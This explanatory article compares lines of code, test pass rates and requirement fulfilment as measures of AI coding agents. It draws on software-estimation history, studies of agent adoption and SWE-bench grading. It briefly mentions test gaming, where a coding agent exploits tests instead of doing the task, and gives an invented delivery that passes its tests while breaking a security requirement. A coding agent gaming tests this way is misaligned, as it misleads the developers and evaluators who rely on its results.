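# Code volume versus requirement fulfilment as measures of AI software engineering ability

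## What do code volume, test results and requirement fulfilment each measure?

Coding agents are AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task. People mostly judge their software engineering ability by three measures. Code volume is the amount of code produced, measured in lines, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review), or as the share of an organisation's code that AI wrote. Test results show how the code behaves on chosen inputs. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, usually report them as a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes every test used for grading. Requirement fulfilment is the extent to which the delivered software meets its specification, including requirements that no test checks.

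Code volume, test results and requirement fulfilment often rank the same software differently, largely because each uses different information about the process of turning a user's need into a working release.

### From a need to a release

Suppose a shop's accountant needs each month's orders in a spreadsheet. Before anyone can build or judge the software, somebody has to turn that need into requirements, each stating one thing the software must do or one property it must have. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018), the international standard for this work, defines a requirement as a statement of a need together with its constraints (limits imposed from outside, such as an existing database) and its conditions (the circumstances in which it applies). The specification is the full set of requirements, written down or otherwise agreed.

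The standard also distinguishes between verifying requirements and validating them. Verification confirms that the requirements are well-formed. Validation confirms that they define the system stakeholders intended, which even well-formed requirements can fail to do.

Boehm pointed out in *Software Engineering Economics* (1984) that an incomplete specification describes a range of possible products, each with its own cost. He judged that cost estimates made when a product was only an idea could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. A finished requirements specification narrowed the factor to 1.5, and a finished product design narrowed it to 1.25. A one-line request to a coding agent leaves a similar range open, and the agent guesses the missing details.

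Developers then write code and tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an oracle, which is whatever decides the correct outcome, such as an assertion in the test, a reference program or a human judge. A requirement can also be written as a test. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to established software engineering knowledge, gives the example of a cash machine. If the account holds $500, the card is valid and the machine has enough cash, a request for $100 must produce $100, a balance of $400 and the returned card. A requirement written this way is far less ambiguous than one in ordinary prose, but somebody still has to think of the other cases, such as a disabled card or an empty cash box.

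After testing, maintainers, the people responsible for a project, review the change and decide whether to accept it. The software is then released to its users.

Anyone can measure code volume by counting lines, without knowing what the software is for. Test results come from running the code, and they cover only the requirements that somebody has turned into tests. Judging requirement fulfilment means comparing the software ready for delivery with the whole specification, which usually takes more work. For example, SWEBOK's *Software Requirements* mentions a call centre that must handle a certain volume of calls, and checking this one requirement may mean building simulation software first.

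### Requirements that nobody writes down

A request or specification states some requirements explicitly and leaves others implicit. A developer who adds a feature must follow the project's conventions and must not cause a regression (breaking behaviour that used to work), even if the request mentions neither. Users also have implicit requirements, since people tend to leave out of a request what they take for granted. *SWEBOK v4* compares two features of an email program, a good spam filter and the ability to handle attachments. The filter would please users more, but a program without attachments would make many of them extremely unhappy.

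Quality requirements concern how well the software works, such as its speed or security. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics* lists quality of service constraints separately from functional requirements, which describe what the software does. A quality requirement may be explicit ("the export finishes within ten seconds") or implicit (one customer cannot read another's data). Under SWEBOK, every requirement must be verifiable, functional ones as individual features and nonfunctional ones at the level of the whole system. Small tests of single functions therefore easily miss quality requirements.

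It is fair to hold a coding agent to an unstated requirement only if the agent could have found it. For example, if all the other screens of an application have a permission check, the check is part of what the project has agreed, and a competent newcomer would see that. It is not fair to hold the agent to a preference that exists only in the head of the person who wrote the tests.

### Lines of code as an estimate of cost

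People first counted lines of code, or instructions, largely to predict what software would cost. Boehm records an early rule of thumb that each person on a large project produces about 150 checked instructions a month. A 1956 analysis of very large programs, of around 100,000 instructions, put the figure at 64. It also attributed only 10 percent of the development effort to coding, with 40 percent going to program and coding specifications and 50 percent to testing.

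The best-known model of this kind is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Boehm published in 1981. In its intermediate version the estimate has the form

effort = *a* × (size)^*b* × *m*

where effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of delivered source instructions. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the type of project, and *m* is the product of 15 multipliers for matters such as required reliability and the programmers' skill. Boehm works through a program of 10,000 instructions for an electronic funds network. Its type gives *a* = 2.8 and *b* = 1.20, hence 2.8 × 10^1.20 = 44 person-months. The multipliers come to 1.35, which raises the estimate to 59. Across 63 projects the model came within 20 percent of the actual effort about 68 percent of the time. More elaborate measures of a program's complexity correlated with effort no better than the plain count did. As a predictor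 of human effort, then, the line count had earned its place.

In that equation, though, a longer program takes more work, and nothing in the formula implies that it is worth more. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the habit of measuring programmers by lines produced per month, which he thought encouraged "insipid code". He argued that anyone who counted lines should treat them as "lines spent", and that the convention of his day put them "on the wrong side of the ledger".

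Boehm cites two experiments that support him. In each, several teams wrote a program to the same overall functional specification. Six teams solving simultaneous linear equations used between 33 and 165 instructions, and seven teams building an interactive cost model used between 1,514 and 4,606. Volume can therefore vary by a factor of three to five for the same task, but these figures don't measure whether the longer programs did the job better.

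A line of code is hard to define consistently across programming languages, according to the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which describes the successor to the original COCOMO model. The manual uses the logical statement as its unit and a checklist to define what belongs in the count.

### Function points: counting what the user gets

Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed a different unit in 1979. According to IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis*, he wanted to measure the size of software by its business functions, because line counts vary so much between languages and development styles. His 1983 guideline, *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, defines productivity as work product divided by work effort and bases the work product on the user's external view. A team could then change its language or tools without changing the measure,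 and a user with no technical training could check the count.

The method has four steps:

1. Count the inputs, outputs and inquiries that cross the application's boundary, the files it keeps, and the files it shares with other applications.
2. Rate each item as simple, average or complex.
3. Multiply each by a weight for its type and rating, and add up the results.
4. Adjust the sum for 14 general characteristics, such as performance and ease of installation.

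Seventeen IBM sites had applied the method to 191 projects by 1983. Together, the projects had 137,000 function points and 9 million lines of code, or about 66 lines per point.

The accountant's export shows how function points differ from a line count. If the exported file has ten columns and draws on two stored files, orders and customers, it counts as one external output of average complexity. That is worth 5 points under the weights in the USC Center for Software Engineering's manual, which leaves out the final adjustment. The manual also lists typical line counts per point of 128 in C, 53 in Java and 27 in Perl. The export would therefore take about 640 lines of C, 265 of Java or 135 of Perl to produce the same spreadsheet.

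Function points reflect what the user asked for more closely than lines of code do, but they measure the amount of functionality regardless of whether it works correctly. Albrecht addressed this with a rule that teams should not count unacceptable work. Management and reviewers had to reject such work before counting began, so the measure depended on their earlier judgement of whether the work met the requirements.

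### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a teaching text on research methods, explains that lines per day has little construct validity as a measure of productivity, because a programmer can write more lines by making the code worse. It gives an example from Apple, which measured its programmers by lines per day in the early 1980s. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the company's QuickDraw graphics library, once reported −2,000 lines after replacing 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm.

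Whether a measure is valid depends on what it is used for. A line count is a fair measure of a codebase's size. Bruneaux says in *Why lines of code fall short as a developer productivity metric* (2026) that a pull request of 5,000 lines plainly needs a different kind of review from one of 50. Problems arise when people also use line counts to judge skill or value.

Another problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* applies this to programmers who know that their employer counts commits and so make more and smaller ones. A measure that is fairly accurate while nobody acts on it can become unreliable once pay, reputation or the training of an AI system depends on it.

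AI has made code volume a weaker sign of human effort, even where nobody deliberately inflates the line count. Bruneaux observes that a developer's output used to be limited by how fast a person could think and type. That limit was part of the reason line counts reflected effort, and it no longer applies where AI writes about half of the code, as in the organisations she describes.

Test results are stronger evidence than code volume because they show what the software does, but they cover only the inputs tried. In 1988 Dijkstra repeated a remark, by then two decades old, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He used a hammer to explain why. Someone who has tried a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can safely trust it with the sizes in between, because its behaviour changes gradually. In a program, changing a single bit can have drastic effects, so success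 on two inputs guarantees nothing about a third.

A passing test provides good evidence about the behaviour it exercises and much weaker evidence about the rest. Boehm describes testing as one way of buying information under uncertainty, worth its price when a wrong decision would be expensive. This description is better than Dijkstra's comparison of the refinement of testing to alchemy, which is too harsh. Goodhart's law also applies, since a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may exploit them instead of doing the task, which is called test gaming.

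Of these measures, requirement fulfilment comes closest to measuring whether the software does what people asked for. It doesn't measure whether anyone needs the product, and it is only as reliable as the specification and the person or procedure that judges whether the requirements were met.

### An invented example: one feature, three deliveries

The following example is invented. The shop asks three coding agents to build the accountant's export, and the feature has six requirements:

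1. A user can export all orders of a chosen month to a spreadsheet file.
2. The first row holds the agreed column names.
3. A comma in a customer's name does not shift the columns.
4. A month without orders produces an error message and no file.
5. Users can export only the orders of their own branch.
6. An export of 50,000 orders finishes within ten seconds.

The fifth requirement concerns security and is implicit. Nobody wrote it down, but every other screen in the application follows it. The sixth is an explicit quality requirement.

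Three of the five tests cover the basic export, the column names and the commas. The fourth checks that an empty month produces no file, and the fifth checks that the error message reads exactly "No orders found".

| Delivery | Lines of code | Tests passed | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 (most) | 5 of 5 (joint first) | 4 of 6 (last) |
| B | 120 (fewest) | 5 of 5 (joint first) | 6 of 6 (joint first) |
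| C | 200 (second) | 4 of 5 (last) | 6 of 6 (joint first) |

Delivery A is long because the agent wrote its own code for making spreadsheet files and its own database query, although the project already had both. The new query leaves out the branch check, so any employee can download every branch's orders. It also fetches orders one at a time, so a large export takes four minutes. No test covers either fault, so the code passes the tests even though it breaks a requirement, which is a false acceptance. Delivery A ranks first by line count because of the duplicated code, which also contains both faults.

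Delivery B calls the project's existing functions, which already provide the branch check and the speed. It passes the tests and fulfils the requirements. Only the line count ranks it last, because that measure treats less code as less output, which also made Atkinson's improvement look like a loss.

Delivery C does everything the shop asked, but it fails a test because its message for an empty month reads "There are no orders for March". The test requires the wording from its writer's own solution, a common phrase that A and B also happened to use. C's failure is a false rejection, which means that a test fails code that meets every requirement. On a benchmark that counts a task as solved only when all tests pass, C would score zero and A would score full marks.

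Better tests would remove the disagreement between test results and requirement fulfilment. If the shop accepted any clear error message and added one test for the branch check and one for speed, A would fail and both B and C would pass. The line count can't be fixed in a similar way. Ranking shorter code higher would give a sensible order here, but it would also favour a 40-line delivery that left out half the feature.

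Counting fulfilled requirements also has limits, because a score of "4 of 6" treats all requirements as equally important. A delivery with the wrong column names and a slow export would get the same score as A, though most shops would mind A's exposed orders far more. The count also doesn't distinguish B from C, but a maintainer may well prefer B's 120 lines to C's 200. Line count is useful here as a rough measure of how much code the maintainer has to read and look after.

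## Does more AI-written code lead to more finished software?

Developers who adopt coding agents finish somewhat more software, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in code. In two large studies from 2026, lines of code rose by 30 to 741 percent after adoption. Releases and completed tasks rose by about 20 percent or less on average, and some of these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

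### What the volume claims count

Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. It also reported eight times more code per engineer.

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits and of pushes, which upload commits, across GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code. According to GitHub's count in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), 110 million pull requests began as an agent's draft in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to more than 40 percent.

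The share of code written by AI can rise without a team producing more code. If a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and an agent later writes 750 of those 1,000 weekly lines, the AI-written share rises to 75 percent while total output stays the same. On GitHub, the volume did grow. Agent-drafted pull requests rose about sixfold while their share rose about two and a half times, so the total number of pull requests must have more than doubled in six months.

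Anthropic's per-engineer figure directly measures code volume. Merged code is better evidence than generated code because it has at least passed whatever review the company requires, whereas maintainers may still reject or rewrite an agent's draft pull request. But none of these figures measures how many features the companies completed, or whether those features did what users needed.

### A case for counting lines

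The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, argues that line counts are somewhat informative about work with agents. Before agents, an engineer who produced 200 lines of working, debugged, production-quality code had an exceptionally good day, and most days yielded 50 or 60. If agents let the same engineer produce a thousand such lines a day, Willison considers that a very meaningful improvement, provided the code is just as maintainable and well tested. He adds that doing so takes a great deal of skill and experience.

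The argument's weak point is its condition that the thousand lines are as good as the sixty, because a line count can't establish that. A feature may also take more lines when an agent writes it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, note that coding agents tend to write more verbose code, which adds lines but nothing of substance.

Willison's argument still holds if agents write more verbose code than humans. If an agent needed three lines for every human line, a thousand agent lines would do the work of about 330 human ones, which is more than the output he gives for an exceptionally good day. A very large rise in debugged code of equal quality is therefore evidence that more work was done, but the size of the rise is a poor estimate of how much more.

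Willison also says that he can produce code a hundred times faster than before but lacks the cognitive capacity to stay on top of a hundred times as much code, a limit that code volume doesn't measure. If understanding code is what limits developers, the gain from extra code should shrink at each stage towards a finished product. Demirer and his co-authors, all economists, tested whether this happens.

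### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages of software production, from writing lines to publishing releases. A release is a packaged version of the software with a version number and a list of changes. They compared three generations of AI tools:

- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. GitHub Copilot offered this in 2022.
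- Interactive agents write and edit code across several files while the developer watches and approves the changes. Claude Code is an example.
- Autonomous agents take a whole task, work on it alone and return a pull request. OpenAI's Codex can work in this way.

The researchers identified who used which tool by combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use. Some tools leave traces in public code. Claude Code, for example, reads a configuration file named CLAUDE.md, so the researchers treated a developer's first commit to such a file as the date they adopted Claude Code.

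The study is a matched event study, which follows an outcome before and after an event and compares it with the outcome for similar people who did not experience the event. The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They required the pull request because developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, and the extra activity could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the tool. They went back a year to avoid comparing adopters with people who were privately using AI.

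The researchers then divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average before adoption, and subtracted the same figure for the matched developer. They had no suitable comparison group for the autonomous agents, since only adopters can have agent-written pull requests, so they measured the agents' output against the developer's earlier baseline.

The study also included placebo tests with two tools that contain no AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run. If activity rose as much and for as long with these tools, the AI results would probably reflect how busy the developers were rather than an effect of AI. The table gives the percentage changes in activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

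| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Interactive agents | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Autonomous agents | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | not measured |
| Docker (no AI) | 183 | 68 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| GitHub Pro (no AI) | 179 | 26 | 14 | −23 | 4 | 8 |

With interactive agents, lines of code rose 741 percent, pull requests 65 percent and releases 20 percent. Some accounts, including Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), wrongly attribute the 741 percent increase to autonomous agents. Lines of code rose 658 percent with those agents, and the study gives no release figure for them because they cannot publish a release themselves.

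In the study's main result, which adds up the effects of all three generations, commits rose 180 percent, the number of projects 50 percent and releases 30 percent. But the releases figure includes only the effects of autocomplete and interactive agents.

The percentages are averages over individual developers, which makes them larger than the growth in total output. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2, a gain of 100 percent, and another who goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10 percent. Their average gain is 55 percent, but together they produce only about 11 percent more. Similarly, the least active quarter of developers gained most from interactive agents, with 217 percent more commits, compared with 62 percent for the most active quarter. The 741 percent average therefore doesn't mean that these developers' combined code grew more than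 eightfold.

The placebo tests support the effect on commits well. Interactive agents raised commits by 109 percent, compared with 23 percent for Docker, which may also make developers more productive. The evidence for releases is weaker. Releases rose by 20 percent with interactive agents and 12 percent with Docker, and the difference could be due to chance given the uncertainty in both estimates. Autocomplete's 10 percent gain is no larger than Docker's. The placebo tests also show that line counts are unreliable, since the number of lines written by Docker adopters nearly tripled without any AI.

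The release figures are also based on fewer developers, because calculating a percentage change requires at least one release before adoption, and most developers had none. For interactive agents, this left about 14,000 cases, compared with about 121,000 for commits. The results differ by tool. Releases rose 29 percent among Claude Code users, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and for interactive work with Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted developers who would gain more from any tool.

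Verbose code could partly explain why lines of code increased more than releases, because it raises only the line count. Demirer and colleagues respond that verbosity cannot inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases, and that AI's effect shrinks across those stages too. They also found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall, which suggests that developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller commits.

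### Why the gains shrink

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of six layers: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with further effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding how they fit together. How much an increase in code raises output at later layers depends on whether the extra code can make up for a lack of that effort.

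Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

A single layer shows what this value implies. Let *X* be the code that enters the layer, *H* the human effort and *Y* the layer's output. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, the formula is

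*Y* = (0.5*X*^(−3) + 0.5*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, then *Y* is also 1. Now keep *H* fixed and increase the code:

- Doubling *X* gives (0.0625 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, so output rises by 21 percent.
- Raising *X* 8.4-fold, which corresponds to the 741 percent, gives 1.26, so output rises by 26 percent.
- If *X* grows without limit, the first term disappears. Output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), which is also about 1.26.

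The first doubling of code brings most of the possible gain, and adding code alone cannot raise output by more than 26 percent. If human effort doubled along with the code, output would double too.

The paper chains several such layers. Demirer and colleagues fitted the chain to the autocomplete results because autocomplete affects only the writing of code. In the best fit, the output of the layer below has a weight of 0.75 and human effort has a weight of 0.25. For a 228 percent rise in lines, the fitted formula gives rises of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent in the five later layers, compared with measured rises of 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent. In this fitted chain, unlimited code at the first layer would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

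Interactive agents did better, with 20 percent more releases. According to the model, this is because they also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. The later a tool is used in the process, the less its effect shrinks before release, so a modest improvement in reviewing could increase releases more than a huge improvement in writing code.

The model also includes the review that AI output needs before use. Suppose a reviewer has two hours and can check four changes an hour. Eight changes become usable whether an agent submits ten or a hundred. If the agent's code improves so that each change takes half as long to check, sixteen of the hundred become usable. Better code can therefore relieve a shortage of reviewers, so it is hard to separate the effects of poor code from those of scarce review time using output figures alone.

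Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the true production process. They fitted two numbers to five results, using data from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and assumed the same numbers apply at every layer. The formula also holds human effort fixed, although developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The 26 percent ceiling illustrates how bottlenecks work and is not a forecast. It would rise if AI took over more of the later stages.

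### New apps and their users

A release has little value if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome Web Store extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play had a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no similar acceleration.

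Total use of the new apps did not increase. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were roughly stable on the App Store and Google Play and continued to fall on the Chrome Web Store. More of the new apps also attracted very few users. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

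The extra apps may be little used because they are of low quality, or because users did not find the good ones among so many others. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. Three months is also a short time for a new app to gain users. Low use is therefore weak evidence that the apps fail to do what their makers intended, but it does rule out that the benefit doubled along with the number of apps.

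### Finished work inside companies

Public projects and app stores leave out most of the software that companies build for their own use or for business customers. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied such software in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, whose platform analyses engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as commits, meetings and completed tasks, between January 2021 and March 2026.

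Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times. For example, one firm might adopt agents in January and another in July. If commits rise by 25 percent at the first firm between January and June, and by 5 percent at the second, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. This method works only if the two firms would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small trials delay adoption by amounts that have little to do with a firm's growth.

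After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30 percent, commits 20 percent and pull requests 23 percent. Earlier AI assistants had much smaller effects, and only the 9 percent rise in commits was statistically significant. These gains are smaller than those in the GitHub study, probably because Chen and Stratton measured adoption by whole firms, including engineers who hardly use the tools.

The data on finished work came from Jira, a program in which teams track their tasks. A Jira issue is a single task, and it counts as resolved once the code is running in the live product. An epic is a whole project or feature. Resolved issues and completed epics both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant. The estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent. An increase of 5 or 10 percent would still fit the data, so the result doesn't show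 that agents had no effect.

The number of issues could stay flat while output grew if each issue became larger. For example, a team that once opened separate issues for an export function and its error messages might now combine them. To test this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, and checked whether the average prediction rose after firms adopted AI. They found no evidence that it did. This finding makes it less likely that larger issues explain the flat count, but the test cannot detect extra work that doesn't affect the information used for the prediction, such as additional tests that nobody mentioned in the issue.

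Job cuts could also have hidden a productivity gain if firms produced the same output with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They ruled out a decline of more than 2.9 percent for the whole workforce, but their estimate for engineers was less precise and did not rule out a decline of up to 13.8 percent.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November 2026 revision of the paper that covers 655 firms and uses data up to August of that year. In this version, lines of code rose 44 percent and resolved issues rose 13.7 percent, an increase that Chen and Stratton consider borderline. The August version had ruled out a 12 percent increase in resolved issues, and the new estimate is above that. Better agents, more experience with them or the different set of firms could each explain the higher estimate. Lines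 of code still rose about three times as much as resolved issues.

### Slow review and poor code

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap mainly to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Woodruff reports that, in the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose 56 percent. Firms also put an estimated 23 percent less labour into coding and 43 percent more into review.

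A review bottleneck and poor code are different problems. If an agent produced ten times as many pull requests, they would have to wait for reviewers even if the code were perfect, so the wait wouldn't measure the agent's ability. Reviewers would send back more of the code if it were poor, even if they had plenty of time.

Either problem could explain the longer waiting times. The comments and revisions are more informative because they concern individual changes. Comments per change rose 39 percent in the November version. Larger changes can explain only a little of this, since lines of code rose 44 percent and pull requests 36 percent, which means the average pull request grew by only about 6 percent. This suggests that the drafts needed more repair than before. Chen and Stratton's model also allows for the possibility that AI lowers the quality of the code that reaches reviewers.

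Reviewers may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated commits caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. A rule like this slows down good code as well as bad. This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it is unclear how many firms did the same.

Woodruff had expected overloaded teams to approve code without reading it properly. He changed his mind after reading the November version, in which bug reports per developer did not change significantly. He now thinks the review bottleneck works as a safeguard even under heavy load, with reviewers catching faults before they reach customers. This is a reasonable reading, although he acknowledges that bug reports are a poor proxy for outages and that firms which pay for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined.

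Adding reviewers would not easily solve the problem. People who already knew the code did 83 percent of the reviews, compared with an expected 17 percent if firms had picked reviewers at random. Review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the system, which is close to the limit Willison described. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise 58 percent by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, the projected rise is 341 percent. The projections depend heavily on the speed of review, and both assume that current relationships will hold for years.

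### How long tasks take

In a 2025 randomised trial, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long programming tasks took with and without AI. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that developers had to spend a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to make it fit for the project.

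Because this trial was randomised, busy periods and enthusiasm for new tools cannot explain the difference, as they might in the studies of GitHub developers and firms. But its developers knew their projects very well, and it tested tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

METR ran a new experiment to update the result, but by February 2026 it considered the data unreliable for measuring AI's effect. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed some of the people who benefited most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on each task. METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but it could not give a reliable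 figure.

### Releases and closed issues are still counts

Releases and resolved issues are better evidence of finished software than lines of code, because a developer or a team has judged the work ready to use, but they don't measure whether it meets the requirements. If the shop in the earlier example tracked the accountant's export as one Jira issue, both deliveries would close it, even though delivery A exposes every branch's orders. The fault would appear in Jira only if somebody later reported it.

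The number of releases also depends on how a team divides its work into releases. A team that switches from monthly to weekly releases will have about four times as many, even if it builds nothing extra. Another team might put twice as many features into each release with no increase in its release count. Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

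A flat count can also hide improvements. In a post about an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, Jellyfish suggested that engineers may use the time they save for more testing, more thorough reviews or reducing technical debt, the weaknesses in code that make later changes slower or riskier. Such work can help the software meet its quality requirements even if it completes no new features. Jellyfish also pointed out that many firms use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. It added that gathering requirements and making design decisions often hold up a project more than coding does, and faster coding will not remove delays that arise before anyone writes code.

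More finished features do not always make software better, either. Willison observes that developers used to have to ask whether a feature was worth the time it took to build. A feature that takes an hour is much easier to justify than one that takes a week. He compares the result to a house whose owner keeps adding rooms. Each new feature could close an issue and appear in a release while the software as a whole becomes less coherent.

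## Why can code pass its tests and still fail to do what was asked?

Test results are better evidence about finished software than counts of releases or closed issues, but most test suites cover only some of the requirements, and some tests require things that nobody asked for. Coding agents also sometimes make tests pass without doing the task. Leading benchmarks have these problems too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

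### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns past work on open-source projects into tasks that a computer can grade. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each task starts from a resolved GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 Python projects. A task has four parts:

- the text of the issue
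- a snapshot of the project's code from before the fix
- tests that fail on the snapshot and must pass once the issue is fixed
- tests that pass on the snapshot and must keep passing, which catch regressions

The agent receives the issue and the snapshot and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grading tests are hidden from the agent. The grader applies the patch, runs both sets of tests and counts the task as solved only if every test passes.

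The tests come from the pull request that resolved the issue, and the human solution in that pull request is the reference patch. The old code therefore fails the tests and at least one correct fix passes them, but other correct fixes may fail and wrong ones may pass.

This design has several strengths. It uses problems real developers had and applies the same check to every agent, and an agent cannot easily fit its code to tests it has never seen. A patch that passes has usually changed the behaviour described in the issue without breaking the features the other tests cover.

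Two later benchmarks use the same method. For SWE-bench Verified, published in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of them public. The leading models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

### A test suite is a sample of the requirements

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite as a sample of the software's intended behaviour. How much we can learn from a pass depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether the tests ran properly.

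Developers often measure coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. High coverage can be misleading because a test may run a line without checking its result. For instance, a test of the accountant's export could create a spreadsheet and check only that the file exists. It would run nearly all the export code and still pass even if every amount were wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much a few untested requirements matter. Suppose a specification has ten requirements, and an agent meets each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The tests check seven requirements and always judge them correctly. Then:

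- The agent passes the tests with probability 0.9^7 = 0.48.
- It meets all ten requirements with probability 0.9^10 = 0.35.
- A delivery that passes breaks at least one of the three untested requirements with probability 1 − 0.9^3 = 0.27.

The agent therefore passes the tests 48 percent of the time but meets the whole specification only 35 percent, so 27 percent of its passing deliveries break a requirement. The table shows how these figures change with the number of requirements tested.

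| Requirements tested | Deliveries that pass | Deliveries that meet all ten | Passing deliveries that break a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 35% | 41% |
| 7 | 48% | 35% | 27% |
| 9 | 39% | 35% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 0% |

In this example, better tests lower the pass rate although the agent has not changed, so a lower score on a stricter benchmark doesn't mean that an agent has become worse. Missing tests also matter less when the agent is more reliable. If it met each requirement with probability 0.99, only 3 percent of the deliveries that pass all seven tests would fail at least one of the three untested requirements.

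Real requirements are not independent. An agent that misunderstands a request may break several at once. In that case, passing the seven tests makes it more likely that the other three requirements are met, and fewer than 27 percent of passing deliveries would break one of them. But the untested requirements may be the harder ones, such as security and speed in the shop example. If the agent met each of those three with probability 0.7, 66 percent of passing deliveries would break at least one.

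### Deciding what the correct result is

Adding test inputs doesn't help unless somebody knows the correct result for each one, a difficulty called the oracle problem. For the accountant's export, the correct total of three orders is easy to work out. It is harder to say whether the file should include a cancelled order, because the request doesn't mention cancellations. Whoever writes the test has to decide, and if a developer decides differently, their code will fail it.

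SWE-bench takes most of its answers from the reference patch and the tests written with it. Maintainers accepted that patch, so it is a reasonable source, but a patch also contains choices unrelated to the issue. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. In 45 of them, the code differed from the developers' own, and some changed a different part of the program.

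The PatchDiff study shows how hard it can be to judge whether a patch is correct. It examined 877 patches that three AI systems had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Running all the tests the projects' developers had written exposed 68 faulty patches. The study then used differential testing, which runs a patch and the reference patch on the same inputs and compares the results. This revealed suspicious differences in 260 patches, including 215 that had passed the developers' full test suites.

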